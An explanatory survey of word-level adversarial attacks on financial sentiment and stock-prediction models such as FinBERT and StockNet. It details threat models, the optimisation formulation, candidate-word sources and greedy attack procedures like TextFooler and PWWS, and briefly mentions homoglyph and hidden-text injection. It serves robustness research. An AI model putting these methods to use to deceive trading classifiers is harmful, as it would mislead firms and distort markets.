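# Word-level adversarial attacks on text classifiers for financial sentiment

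## What is a word-level attack on a financial sentiment classifier?

A word-level attack on a financial sentiment classifier changes one or a few words in a financial text so that the classifier gives it a different label, while a human reader still takes much the same message from it. The classifier is a model that labels news, company filings or social media posts as positive, negative or neutral for the company or asset concerned. Investment firms use these labels in trading decisions, and economists use them to build indices of market mood.

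A word-level attack can change as little as one word. In 2022, a paper by Xie, Wang and colleagues, *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, used a tweet saying that the mining company BHP had announced the demerger of its non-core assets, with "details expected to be filled in on Tuesday". The researchers made a copy, replacing only "filled" with "exercised". Given just the genuine tweet, the model under attack predicted that BHP's shares would go up. When the researchers added the altered copy to the input as a quote tweet (a repost with the sender's own text attached), the model predicted that the shares would go down. The altered copy is clumsy English, but it contains no bad news about BHP.

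The victim model, the model an attacker tries to mislead, was StockNet. StockNet forecasts share prices and does not label sentiment, so applying the BHP result to sentiment classifiers requires some care.

### How the classifiers turn words into labels

The simplest classifiers count words. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a word list for finance in 2011 because many words mean something different in a company filing than in ordinary speech. *How understanding sentiment can help improve investment outcomes*, a note from the asset manager AXA IM, describes a rule that counts "adverse" and "underperform" as negative and "profitable" and "bullish" as positive, and classifies a sentence as positive if positive words make up the highest proportion. Anyone who has the list can predict the effect of an edit, since swapping a listed word for an unlisted synonym changes the count.

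FinBERT, the model most often attacked in this literature, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It is BERT, a general model of English, trained further on financial news and on sentences that people had labelled for sentiment. FinBERT splits a sentence into word pieces, computes for each piece a list of numbers that depends on all the other pieces, and converts the result into a probability for each of the three labels. It has 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and Cioboata and Bildea (2026) ran it on a local workstation for *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*. "FinBERT" without a suffix usually means the version that Dogu Araci released in 2019. FinBERT-Tone is a separate model trained on analyst reports.

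FinGPT is an open-source project that further trains a general-purpose large language model on financial text. The model receives an instruction and a sentence, and the word it generates in reply is the classification. A related system, Instruct-FinGPT, learned the task from a small set of labelled sentences rewritten as instructions.

A prompted general model works similarly but without the financial training. The user writes a request for one of three labels, adds the text, and uses the reply as the label. For instance, *Using ChatGPT to Generate NLP-Driven Investment Strategies* (CFA Institute, 2025) used ChatGPT to extract and score headlines from Bloomberg's daily market summaries, then turned the scores into a strategy for the Nasdaq.

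*Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) compared word lists, finance-trained transformers and prompted models on 2,264 sentences of financial news on which all human annotators had agreed.

| Model | How it gets its label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Loughran–McDonald | word list | 64.3% |
| FinBERT-Tone | fine-tuned transformer | 91.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) | prompted general model | 92.1% |
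| Claude Opus 4.5 | prompted general model | 93.6% |
| FinBERT | fine-tuned transformer | 97.2% |

The scores in the top and bottom rows can mislead. About 61% of these sentences are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would do almost as well as the word list. FinBERT had been trained on the dataset that the test sentences came from. AXA IM ran a smaller test on 300 *Financial Times* items that its staff had classified by hand. FinBERT matched the human label on 81.7% of them, and the Loughran–McDonald list matched it on 54.0%. The 81.7% figure is probably closer to what a user should expect from FinBERT on new text.

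Word lists, FinBERT and large language models are all in current use. AXA IM began with the Loughran–McDonald word list and now runs a FinBERT model over transcripts of companies' quarterly earnings calls. *Measuring sentiment news with transformer-based language models* (Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank working paper, used FinBERT to label 143,755 news articles sentence by sentence. It describes dictionary methods as still standard in economics and finance, as did *Sentiment spin* (Leippold, 2023). The German asset manager Quoniam has added large language models to its sentiment strategy, as Lipsky (2026) reported in October in *How Quoniam boosted its sentiment strategy by adding an LLM*. It puts more than 1.5 million articles a day through them to produce signals for equity index futures, bonds and currencies, according to Markets Media Europe's *This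 Week from Trader TV* (2026). There is much less evidence that FinGPT is used commercially. It appears mainly as a research model and as a second target in attack studies.

Firms still use FinBERT in large part because it is cheap. *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* (2026) reports that GPT-4 costs roughly 300 to 500 times as much per document and takes 20 to 40 times as long. GPT-4 is an old model, and prices have dropped steeply since. In *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, the newsletter writer tommijohnsen argues that firms can now afford to run stronger general models on headlines and should ask whether they can afford the small models' errors. Still, a firm with a working FinBERT pipeline has little reason to replace it until someone shows that those errors cost money.

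### Sentiment labels and price forecasts

A sentiment classifier judges the sentiment of a text, while a stock-movement model uses texts and past prices to make a forecast. For example, StockNet (Yumo Xu and Shay Cohen, 2018) uses several days of tweets about a share and the share's price history to predict whether its price will rise or fall the next day. In their survey *Natural language processing in finance*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) keep the two tasks separate and treat forecasting as the main application of sentiment analysis.

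Sentiment classifiers are scored against human judgement, while StockNet is scored against share prices. The researchers labelled a day "up" if the share gained more than 0.55% and "down" if it lost more than 0.5%, and discarded the days in between. Forecasting is also far harder: Xie and colleagues put the best accuracy on next-day moves at only about 60%, while good sentiment classifiers reach 90% or more on clear sentences.

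That gap makes a stock forecaster easier to attack in one way and harder in another. A forecaster that is right six times in ten presumably gives close to even odds on many days, so a small change may be enough to reverse its prediction. But an altered tweet is only one of many inputs to StockNet, which also uses prices that the attacker cannot alter, whereas a sentiment classifier usually has only the sentence it is classifying. An attack success rate against StockNet therefore gives no direct estimate of the rate against FinBERT. This matters because the study by Xie and colleagues is the best-known one in finance to set a strict limit on changed words, and all three models it attacked predict stock movements.

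Good sentiment labels do not necessarily yield good forecasts. Bisharat and Hean compared each model's sentiment scores for 221 quarterly earnings announcements by 15 large American companies with what happened next. Several models' scores rose and fell with the earnings surprise, the gap between reported earnings and analysts' expectations. But none of the twelve models in the main comparison, nor Claude Opus 4.5, produced scores with a statistically significant link to the next day's share return. The sample is small and covers only heavily followed companies, so the study could have missed a weak link.

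The literature often merges them all the same. Kirtac and Germano (2024), in *Enhanced Financial Sentiment Analysis and Trading Strategy Development Using Large Language Models*, trained models on news articles with "sentiment" labels taken from share returns. An article counted as positive if the company's shares beat the market over the three days from publication, and as negative otherwise. A glowing report on a company whose shares then slipped would be a negative example. The confusion also runs the other way. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, named stock prediction in their title, yet the victim and the benchmark in their abstract are FinBERT and a set of sentences with sentiment labels. The dataset is a better guide than the title to what a study attacked, and four datasets account for most of the work:

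- Financial PhraseBank (2014) contains about 5,000 sentences of English financial news, for which sixteen annotators with financial expertise supplied the sentiment labels.
- Twitter Financial News Sentiment (2022) contains short and more informal posts about companies and markets, also with sentiment labels.
- SEntFiN (2022) contains news sentences from a wider range of companies and sectors, and ties the sentiment to the particular company or other entity in the sentence.
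- The StockNet dataset (2018) contains 57,533 tweets about 88 shares from 2014 to 2016, with labels that come from price movements.

### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, takes a definition like this one from general machine learning and applies it to market data. An attacker can easily keep changes to numerical data small, shifting thousands of values by amounts too small to notice. This is not possible with text, because every word substitution is visible and a single one can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

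Definitions of attacks on text include conditions about the reader. *Breaking BERT* (2025), a study of attacks on Twitter sentiment models, requires that an attack change the model's prediction, leave people's reading of the sentiment unchanged, and keep the text fluent. Replacing "expensive" with "cheap" fails because it changes the sentiment for human readers as well as the model. In the paper's example, replacing "little" with "petite" and "dying" with "craving" passes because the text stays positive and still reads naturally.

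In symbols, let *x* be a text with correct label *y*, and let *f* be a classifier that gets it right, so that *f*(*x*) = *y*. An altered text *x*′ is a word-level adversarial example if

- *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*,
- a competent reader would still give *x*′ the label *y*, and
- *x*′ differs from *x* in at most *b* words.

The number *b* is the perturbation budget, which in the BHP case was one word in one tweet. A program can check the budget and the change of label exactly, but checking the condition about the reader requires people or an automatic substitute. That condition constrains attacks on a stock-movement model much less, because the correct label is a price move, and rewording a tweet in a historical dataset cannot change the price. The new tweet must still resemble the old one in meaning, which Xie and colleagues tried to ensure by drawing replacements from sets of near-synonyms. Their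 similarity measure reflects the contexts in which words occur, and traders both fill orders and exercise options, which may be why "exercised" replaced "filled".

Cioboata and Bildea use the word "attack" for almost the reverse procedure. They replaced a financial term with its opposite, so that Neste Oil's operating profit, which had risen to EUR 145 million, became an operating cost that had risen to the same amount. They counted a success when FinBERT's label did not change. An ordinary attack succeeds when the label changes even though the meaning has not. A model can have both faults, but their success rate of 90.85% is not comparable with the success rate of an ordinary attack.

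Posting false news is also different from a word-level attack. In 2013 a hacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and markets fell. Xie and colleagues mention the episode but rightly exclude it from their definition, because the message deceived people too and would have misled even a perfectly accurate classifier.

Word-level edits are larger than character swaps and smaller than inserted clauses. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) used both of these other methods in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*. They replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking ones from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "А" for a Latin "A", so that the software could no longer match the headline to the right share. They also inserted clauses of bad news that a web page's formatting code hides from human visitors but leaves in the text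 that a model receives. In both cases the reader sees the original headline, so there is no new wording whose meaning they could compare with it.

Paraphrasing changes whole sentences rather than individual words. Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, had the general-purpose model GPT-4o rewrite entire financial sentences. In an example that tommijohnsen gives, "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" becomes a statement that profit "increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million". A classifier can label the first version positive and the second neutral. The rewrite drops the percentage, moves the comparison and changes the verb, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the sentences differ.

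Word-level attacks change the words at chosen positions in a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. Word substitution replaces a word with another, usually a supposed synonym. Word deletion removes a word, and Xie and colleagues treat it as a special case of substitution in which the replacement is a blank padding token. Because the positions are fixed and countable, an attacker can state the task as an optimisation problem with a hard limit on the number of changes. This is harder to do with hidden text or free paraphrase.

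### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can use them to compute gradients, which show how fast the model's error would grow if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. Gradients let the attacker find promising edits without testing each one. Xie and colleagues assumed white-box access when they attacked StockNet.

An attacker with black-box access sees only the classifier's outputs, and the attack is much easier when those include probabilities. If they do, the attacker can submit a trial edit, see the probability of "positive" fall from 0.90 to 0.70, and keep the edit. If the classifier returns only a label, most trial edits leave it unchanged, so the attacker learns little about which edit came closest to changing it. The attacker can instead collect the target's labels for a large number of made-up texts, train a local model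 to imitate them, and design the attack against that model in the hope that it will also work on the target.

The white-box assumption is more realistic for FinBERT than it sounds, because anyone can download the public version with its parameters. If a firm has trained its own variant, outsiders do not have those parameters, but they might use the public model as a ready-made substitute. Rizvani and colleagues assume that the attacker knows even less. Their attacker knows that a trading system matches headlines to shares and scores their sentiment, and knows one share that the system trades, but does not know the models' parameters or the rest of the portfolio.

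The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are not always reliable. Leippold and Turetken describe their paraphrasing attack as white-box, while the review by tommijohnsen describes the same method as purely black-box because it uses no gradients. But according to that review, the method picks the paraphrase that is close to the original in GPT-4o's representations and distant from it in the target model's. This requires the target's internal representations, which a service that returned only labels would not supply. The attack therefore needs more access than a black-box setting offers, but less than a gradient method uses.

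### What the attacker can touch

Even an attacker who knows the model needs a way to get words into its input. In a manipulation attack, the attacker alters the original text, and the classifier receives the altered version instead of the original. In a concatenation attack, the attacker leaves the original unchanged and adds text beside it. Xie and colleagues used concatenation in their main experiments because a malicious Twitter user can't edit other people's tweets but can quote them. The attack worked much better when they let the altered tweet replace the original.

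In a concatenation attack, adding any tweet, even a benign one, changes the input, so a changed forecast does not by itself show that the chosen word caused the change. Xie and colleagues therefore also ran attacks with random alterations for comparison.

Adding a new post also works better against some models than others. StockNet combines all of a day's tweets before it makes a forecast, so a new tweet can change the effect of the others. A classifier such as FinBERT, run on one text at a time, labels the new post separately and doesn't change the original's label. The new post can then do damage only later, when the firm averages or otherwise combines the labels. Most word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers are therefore manipulation attacks, which assume that the attacker can change the original text.

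It is debatable whether anyone has that control. The newsletter klementoninvesting, in *tripping up sentiment indicators*, objects that hedge funds get their text from Twitter or official news feeds, so an attacker would have to break into the feed. This is a strong objection to attacks by outsiders who want to change someone else's article. Rizvani and colleagues partly agree. They consider tampering at a professional news vendor very unlikely and focus more on a compromised publishing system or a rogue editor.

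The objection applies less to the people who write the text. A company drafts its own press releases and filings, so it can choose "reached" over "rose to" without breaking into any system. Leippold observed in 2023 that companies were already adapting the language of their disclosures to machine readers. A company that tests several truthful wordings on a public copy of FinBERT and publishes the one with the best score has carried out the search that a word-level attack requires, although many people would hesitate to call it an attack.

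## How is a limit on changed words turned into an optimisation problem?

An attacker who may change any word in any of a day's tweets about a share has too many options to test one by one, and so needs an exact statement of which edits the budget allows and which of them is best. In Xie and colleagues' formulation, the attacker chooses a tweet, a word in that tweet, and a replacement for that word.

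The formulation is adapted from *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which attacks models that summarise computer code. The attacker picks at most *k* places in a program and renames a variable or inserts a harmless print statement at each. These edits automatically preserve the program's meaning, since renaming a variable throughout a program never changes what the program computes. Replacing a word in a tweet can change the tweet's meaning, so whether an edit preserves it depends on which replacements the attacker permits.

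### The three choices as switches

Suppose a model forecasts whether a share will rise or fall on day *t* + 1, using the tweets and prices of day *t* and of the *h* days before it. Write *w*ᵢⱼ for word *j* of tweet *i* on day *t*, and *S*(*w*ᵢⱼ) for its candidate set, the list of words that may replace it. Three sets of switches, each either 0 or 1, describe an attack:

- *m*ᵢ is 1 if the attacker alters tweet *i*.
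- *z*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the attacker picks word *j* of tweet *i* for a change.
- *u*ᵢⱼₖ is 1 if the replacement for that word is candidate number *k*, written *S*ₖ(*w*ᵢⱼ).

The word that ends up in the altered tweet is then

*w*′ᵢⱼ = (1 − *m*ᵢ*z*ᵢⱼ) · *w*ᵢⱼ + *m*ᵢ*z*ᵢⱼ · Σₖ *u*ᵢⱼₖ *S*ₖ(*w*ᵢⱼ).

The formula can multiply and add words because each word is represented by a list of numbers. If *m*ᵢ or *z*ᵢⱼ is 0, the second half of the formula becomes 0 and the original word stays. If both are 1, the first half becomes 0 and the chosen candidate replaces the original word. To replace "filled", the thirteenth of the 16 words in the BHP tweet, with "exercised", the attack sets *m* to 1 only for that tweet, *z* to 1 only at position 13, and *u* to 1 for "exercised".

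The limits on the attacker are limits on how many switches may be on:

- Σᵢ *m*ᵢ ≤ *b*ₛ, where *b*ₛ is the tweet budget, the largest number of tweets the attacker may alter.
- Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ ≤ *b* for every tweet *i*, where *b* is the word budget.
- Σₖ *u*ᵢⱼₖ = 1 for every word, so that each chosen word gets exactly one replacement.

The word budget applies to each tweet separately, so the attacker can change up to *b*ₛ × *b* words in total. Xie and colleagues set both budgets to 1 in their main experiments.

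The same formula covers deletion if *u* can only be the padding token, a blank symbol that models often use to fill short texts up to a standard length. "Replacing" a word then means blanking it out, and the attacker chooses only the tweet and which word to blank. This differs slightly from real deletion, because a posted tweet contains no blank and its later words move up one place, so a careful attacker would also test the tweet with the word removed and the gap closed.

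The switches cover only the tweets of day *t*. The model also uses earlier tweets, but Xie and colleagues hold these fixed because an attacker cannot add tweets to past days. They also assume the attacker cannot change prices, which come from public records. Each day's problem is set up separately, without carrying over tweets altered on earlier days. A real attacker who posted daily would have several altered tweets in the model's window at once, which might make the attack stronger than the formulation allows.

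### Why the paper minimises a loss

Among all the attacks within budget, the attacker wants the one that makes the model most wrong. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, −log *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer *y*. It is near 0 when the model is confident and right, and it grows as that probability shrinks. The whole problem is then:

maximise −log *p*(*y* | *c*′ ∪ *C*, *P*) over *m*, *z* and *u*, within the three limits above.

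Here *c*′ is the set of altered tweets, *C* is the set of genuine tweets from day *t* − *h* to day *t*, and *P* is the prices for the same days. The symbol ∪ means that the model receives both sets of tweets, as it does in the concatenation attack. In a manipulation attack, the altered tweets would replace their originals in *C*.

Xie and colleagues write "min" where this formula has "maximise". They minimise an "attack loss", *L*, and say that they use cross-entropy for it, as Srikant and colleagues do. This loss must be either the negative of the ordinary cross-entropy or the cross-entropy measured against the wrong answer, because their greedy solver looks for the tweets and words with the "highest increases in prediction loss". Minimising the ordinary cross-entropy, measured against the correct answer, would instead find the tweet that helps the model most. Liu and colleagues also minimise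 cross-entropy, but state that they measure it against the output the attacker wants.

For a model with two possible answers, both readings lead to the same edit, because any edit that raises the cross-entropy for one answer lowers it for the other. For example, if an edit lowers the probability of "up", the correct answer, from 0.60 to 0.45, the cross-entropy for "up" rises from 0.51 to 0.80 and the cross-entropy for "down" falls from 0.92 to 0.60.

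The choice of loss matters when a sentiment classifier has three labels. Suppose one edit to a positive sentence leaves FinBERT with probabilities of 0.40 for positive, 0.35 for neutral and 0.25 for negative, while another leaves 0.42, 0.55 and 0.03. A search that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first edit because it gives the correct label a lower probability, but only the second changes the predicted label, from positive to neutral. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) uses the gap between FinBERT's raw score for the correct label and its highest score for any other label. This fits the goal better because the predicted label changes when the gap becomes negative. A gap of this kind is probably also the better choice when adapting the formula of Xie and colleagues to FinBERT.

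### How many attacks a budget allows

A day might have 10 tweets of 15 words each, with 8 candidate replacements for every word. Each tweet then contains 105 pairs of words, any two words can be replaced in 8 × 8 = 64 ways, and the 10 tweets form 45 pairs.

| Changes | Possible substitution attacks | Possible deletion attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One word in one tweet | 10 × 15 × 8 = 1,200 | 150 |
| Two words in one tweet | 10 × 105 × 64 = 67,200 | 1,050 |
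| Two words in each of two tweets | 45 × (105 × 64)² ≈ 2.03 billion | 496,125 |

If the model took a hundredth of a second per forecast, an attacker could try every substitution in the first row in 12 seconds and every one in the second row in about 11 minutes. The third row would take 235 days for one share on one trading day. Each further word multiplies the number of combinations again, and *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes this exponential growth. Liu and colleagues let the attacker pick any sequence of tokens from the model's vocabulary, and they call this version of the search NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Attackers therefore examine only a small part of the search space. Xie and colleagues tried a greedy solver and a gradient-based one.

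Xie and colleagues used the budget in the first row, one word in one tweet, for their best-known results. That allows only 1,200 possible edits, and trying them all would find the best attack for certain and show how often the faster solvers miss it. The paper instead compares its solvers with random edits, which are much easier to beat.

If an exhaustive search finds that none of the 1,200 edits changes the forecast, it also proves that the model is safe on that day against that budget and those candidates. A partial search that finds nothing may have missed an edit that works. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same point about searches over paraphrases, where a successful attack proves a weakness but a failed one is only weak evidence of robustness.

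### Where the candidate words come from

The number of possible attacks also depends on the 8 candidates. FinBERT's vocabulary has 30,522 word pieces, and if any of them could replace any of the 150 words, a single change would allow about 4.6 million attacks, most of them gibberish. A candidate set reduces the search and is supposed to keep the meaning intact.

Many attacks build the set of candidate replacements for each word from word embeddings, which represent words as points in space using lists of numbers. In GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings from 2014, words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. Xie and colleagues took each word's nearest GloVe neighbours as its synonyms. More recently, in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh (2026) also uses GloVe to propose replacements.

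The weakness is that opposites also occur in similar contexts. A share price can rise or fall in otherwise identical sentences. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić et al., 2016) lists the nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Two of the five are opposites, so an attacker using raw GloVe neighbours could make almost the same swap to "cheap" that *Breaking BERT* rules out.

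Counter-fitting is the standard way to stop word embeddings from placing antonyms close together. Mrkšić and colleagues took 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms from existing dictionaries. They adjusted the embeddings to move antonyms apart until their vectors were at least at right angles, move synonyms together, and otherwise keep nearby words at roughly their old distances. Afterwards the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The method works best on pairs listed in the dictionaries, although some unlisted pairs also improved. The vocabulary came from film and television subtitles, so an attacker working on financial text should check pairs such as "upgrade" and "downgrade" by hand.

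*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a widely used word-substitution attack based on counter-fitted embeddings. For each word, TextFooler takes up to 50 neighbours whose cosine similarity with the original is at least 0.7. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way. TextFooler then drops candidates with a different part of speech. This filter helps with grammar but doesn't screen out opposites such as "rose" and "fell", which are both past-tense verbs.

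WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of English, lists synonyms directly but groups them by sense, so an attack can pick a synonym from the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of "I highly recommend it", where "commend" could replace "recommend" but "urge", a synonym in another sense, could not. They examined 26,600 substitutions made by a WordNet-based attack on news articles and found that 20% matched the sense of the original word, while 75% came from another sense. Many financial terms, such as "interest", "share" and "bond", also have an everyday meaning, so the problem is unlikely to be milder in financial text.

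The remaining common source of substitutes is a masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to predict missing words in sentences. The attacker either hides a word and takes the model's top predictions, or leaves the word visible and takes the words to which the model assigns high probability in that position. These substitutes are usually grammatical, but they can change the facts. For example, "rose" and "fell" are both likely predictions for the gap in "operating profit ___ to EUR 145m".

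Chiang and Lee counted what sets of 30 candidates contained on average, using WordNet to decide what was a synonym or an antonym.

| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, any sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the same word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted GloVe | 1.23 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.72 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

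WordNet uses a strict definition of synonymy, so some of the words in the last column may be acceptable in context. Even so, "synonyms" is a very loose description of an attack's 30 candidates. Shorter lists would contain fewer unsuitable words, but they also lower the success rate, so researchers have little incentive to use them.

### Other ways to set the budget

The simplest budget is a limit on the number of changed words, which is also used outside finance. *TextHacker* (2022) defines the space around a text as the texts that differ from it in at most δ words. Other researchers make the number of changes part of the attacker's goal. For example, the attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) is designed to fool the model while changing as few words as possible.

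Many studies report the percentage of words changed. Against BERT, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in film reviews averaging 20 words, and 6.1% in reviews averaging 215. That is about 3 words in the shorter reviews and 13 in the longer ones. A percentage cap favours the attacker on long texts because it allows more changes. A 10% cap allows one change in a 15-word tweet and 21 in a 215-word review. Attacks on general text classifiers often change a fifth of a short article, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well an attack would work if it could change only one word in a headline.

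A distance limit in embedding space controls how far each replacement may lie from the original word. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020), for example, allows a distance of up to 0.5 between counter-fitted vectors. Such a limit doesn't restrict the number of replacements, so it works better as a rule for building candidate sets than as the only limit on an attack.

The last common type of limit applies to the whole sentence. Jin and colleagues require that the label change and that Sim(*x*′, *x*) ≥ ε, where Sim is the cosine similarity between the two sentences' embeddings and ε is a threshold. In their study of FinBERT, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari instead limit the distance between the embeddings to at most η. If both embeddings have length 1, this is equivalent to a cosine similarity of at least 1 − η²/2, so η = 0.5 means a similarity of at least 0.875.

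A minimum similarity between sentence embeddings is a lax limit in practice, though it seems the closest to what a reader cares about. Sentence embeddings change little when one or two words are replaced, whatever the words are. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per article with random common words, and the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, while attacks often set the threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms gave about the same similarity as replacing them with synonyms.

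TextFooler's published algorithm applies its similarity threshold by comparing each trial text with the current altered text, which may already contain several changes. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) points out that the final text can then end up much further from the original than the threshold suggests. Three steps that each keep a similarity of 0.95 could, in the worst case, leave a similarity of 0.58 with the original.

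For headlines and tweets, a count of changed words is the better choice because anyone can check it and it is defined the same way in every study. It doesn't measure whether the meaning has changed, so it needs separate rules about which words the attacker may change.

### Words that an attack on financial text must leave alone

Most single words in a film review can be changed without altering what happened, but a financial sentence consists mostly of facts. In "Neste Oil reports operating profit rose to EUR 145m from EUR 112m", changing either figure or the currency falsifies the result. Changing the company's name attributes the news to another firm, and in a tweet, changing the ticker might also stop the model's data feed from collecting the message. "Profit" cannot be replaced with "revenue", which is a different line in the accounts. Even "to" and "from" indicate the direction of the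 change.

"Rose" can be replaced with "increased" or "climbed" without changing the facts, but "soared" would exaggerate them and "fell" would reverse them. Negations cannot be altered without changing the facts. Deleting "not" from "did not meet expectations" uses a budget of only one word and reverses the statement.

Cioboata and Bildea applied some of these rules by telling the language model that edited their sentences to leave numbers, percentages, dates, company names and currency symbols unchanged. They let the model change the accounting terms because their test depended on reversing them, but an ordinary attack has to leave those terms unchanged too.

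To add these rules to the formula, the attacker fixes *z*ᵢⱼ at 0 for each protected word and restricts *S*(*w*ᵢⱼ) for each direction word to verbs with the same direction and similar strength. The Neste sentence has 12 words, so 8 candidates for each would allow 96 one-word edits. Under the rules, only "reports" and "rose" can change. If "reports" keeps its 8 candidates and "rose" has three acceptable substitutes, 11 edits remain. The attacker can try all 11 without an optimiser, and far fewer of these attacks would probably succeed.

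The constraints used by Xie and colleagues include no such protections. TextFooler skips very common words such as "the", "when" and "none", which may protect a few negations by accident, but it can still change "rose" and "profit". In one altered tweet that Xie and colleagues print, "Top Buy Stocks" becomes "Top unsettled Stocks", which removes the recommendation. This still counts as a success against a stock forecaster, which is scored on price moves. But a sentiment classifier that changed its label from positive to neutral after the same edit would arguably be right, so counting the change as a successful attack would overstate the classifier's weakness.

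## How does a greedy search choose the words?

A greedy search makes the single change that helps most at the moment, keeps it, and looks for the next one. It never goes back to undo a change. Most greedy attacks on text follow this procedure:

1. Submit the original sentence and note the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.
2. Remove each word in turn, submit the shortened sentence, and record how far that probability falls. The fall is the word's importance score.
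3. Rank the words by importance score, highest first.
4. Take the top word and submit the sentence once with each of its candidate replacements.
5. Keep the replacement that lowers the probability most.
6. Stop if the label has changed or the budget is spent. Otherwise go to the next word in the ranking and leave the earlier changes in place.

The attacker needs the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients, so black-box access is enough. The best-known greedy attacks date from 2019 and 2020, and researchers still compare new attacks with them. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers for Bangla text, describes two of them, TextFooler and BAE, as standard baselines. Cioboata and Bildea say that recent work in finance has moved from word-level edits towards paraphrasing whole sentences.

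### TextFooler

TextFooler follows the six steps closely. For a sentence *x* with correct label *y*, the importance of a word *w* is

*I*(*w*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x* without *w*).

TextFooler scores each word by how much the original label's probability falls when the word is removed. If the removal changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability. Suppose FinBERT gives "Neste Oil reports operating profit rose to EUR 145m from EUR 112m" a probability of 0.90 for positive and 0.08 for neutral (these figures are invented). Without "reports", positive falls to 0.89, so the score is 0.01. Without "profit", it falls to 0.80, so the score is 0.10. Without "rose", positive falls to 0.40 and neutral rises to 0.52, which changes the label, so the score is 0.50 + 0.44 = 0.94. TextFooler therefore tries to replace "rose" first.

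TextFooler then tests the candidates that pass its filters. If any change the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original, as measured by sentence embeddings. If none does, it picks the one that most lowers the correct label's probability, or keeps the original word if no candidate lowers it. TextFooler works down its list of words until the label changes or the words run out. It has no fixed limit on how many words it changes, so an attacker restricted to one word has to add that limit.

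A weakness of step 2 is that it measures the effect of deleting a word, while the attacker will replace it. The most important word can therefore be one of the hardest to exploit. For example, "rose" matters a great deal to the label, but replacing it with "increased" or "climbed" may leave the probability almost unchanged because those words convey the same good news.

Ranking by deletion works much better than picking words at random when the number of changes is limited. Jin and colleagues let TextFooler change its usual share of words in short film reviews but chose the words at random. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 68.3%. With the ranking, it fell to 11.5%. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) found almost no difference when each search could continue through all the words. On similar reviews, with WordNet synonyms as candidates, random order succeeded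 on 53.4% of texts and deletion ranking on 54.0%. The ranking mostly reduces the number of changes needed, so it matters most to an attacker who can change only one or two words.

### What PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE change

Three other attacks keep the same loop but change the ranking, the candidates or both. They are PWWS, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019); BERT-Attack, from *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020); and BAE, from *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020).

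| Attack | How it scores a word | Where the candidates come from |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | deletes it | counter-fitted word embeddings |
| PWWS | replaces it with an "unknown" token, and also tests its best substitute | WordNet synonyms, and other names for named entities |
| BERT-Attack | hides it behind BERT's mask token | BERT's predictions with the word visible |
| BAE | deletes it | BERT's predictions with the word hidden |

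PWWS deals directly with the weakness of deletion. For every word it finds the substitute that lowers the correct label's probability most, and calls that fall Δ*P*. It also measures the word's saliency, *S*, which is the fall when an "unknown" token takes the word's place. Its score for word *i* is

*H*ᵢ = softmax(*S*)ᵢ × Δ*P*ᵢ,

where softmax(*S*)ᵢ = exp(*S*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*S*ₖ) turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights usually differ little. Suppose that one word has a saliency of 0.30 and a best substitute that lowers the probability by 0.10, while another has a saliency of 0.10 and a substitute that lowers it by 0.25. The more salient word gets a weight only 1.22 times as large, so PWWS changes the other one, where the substitute does more damage. A ranking by saliency alone would start with the wrong word.

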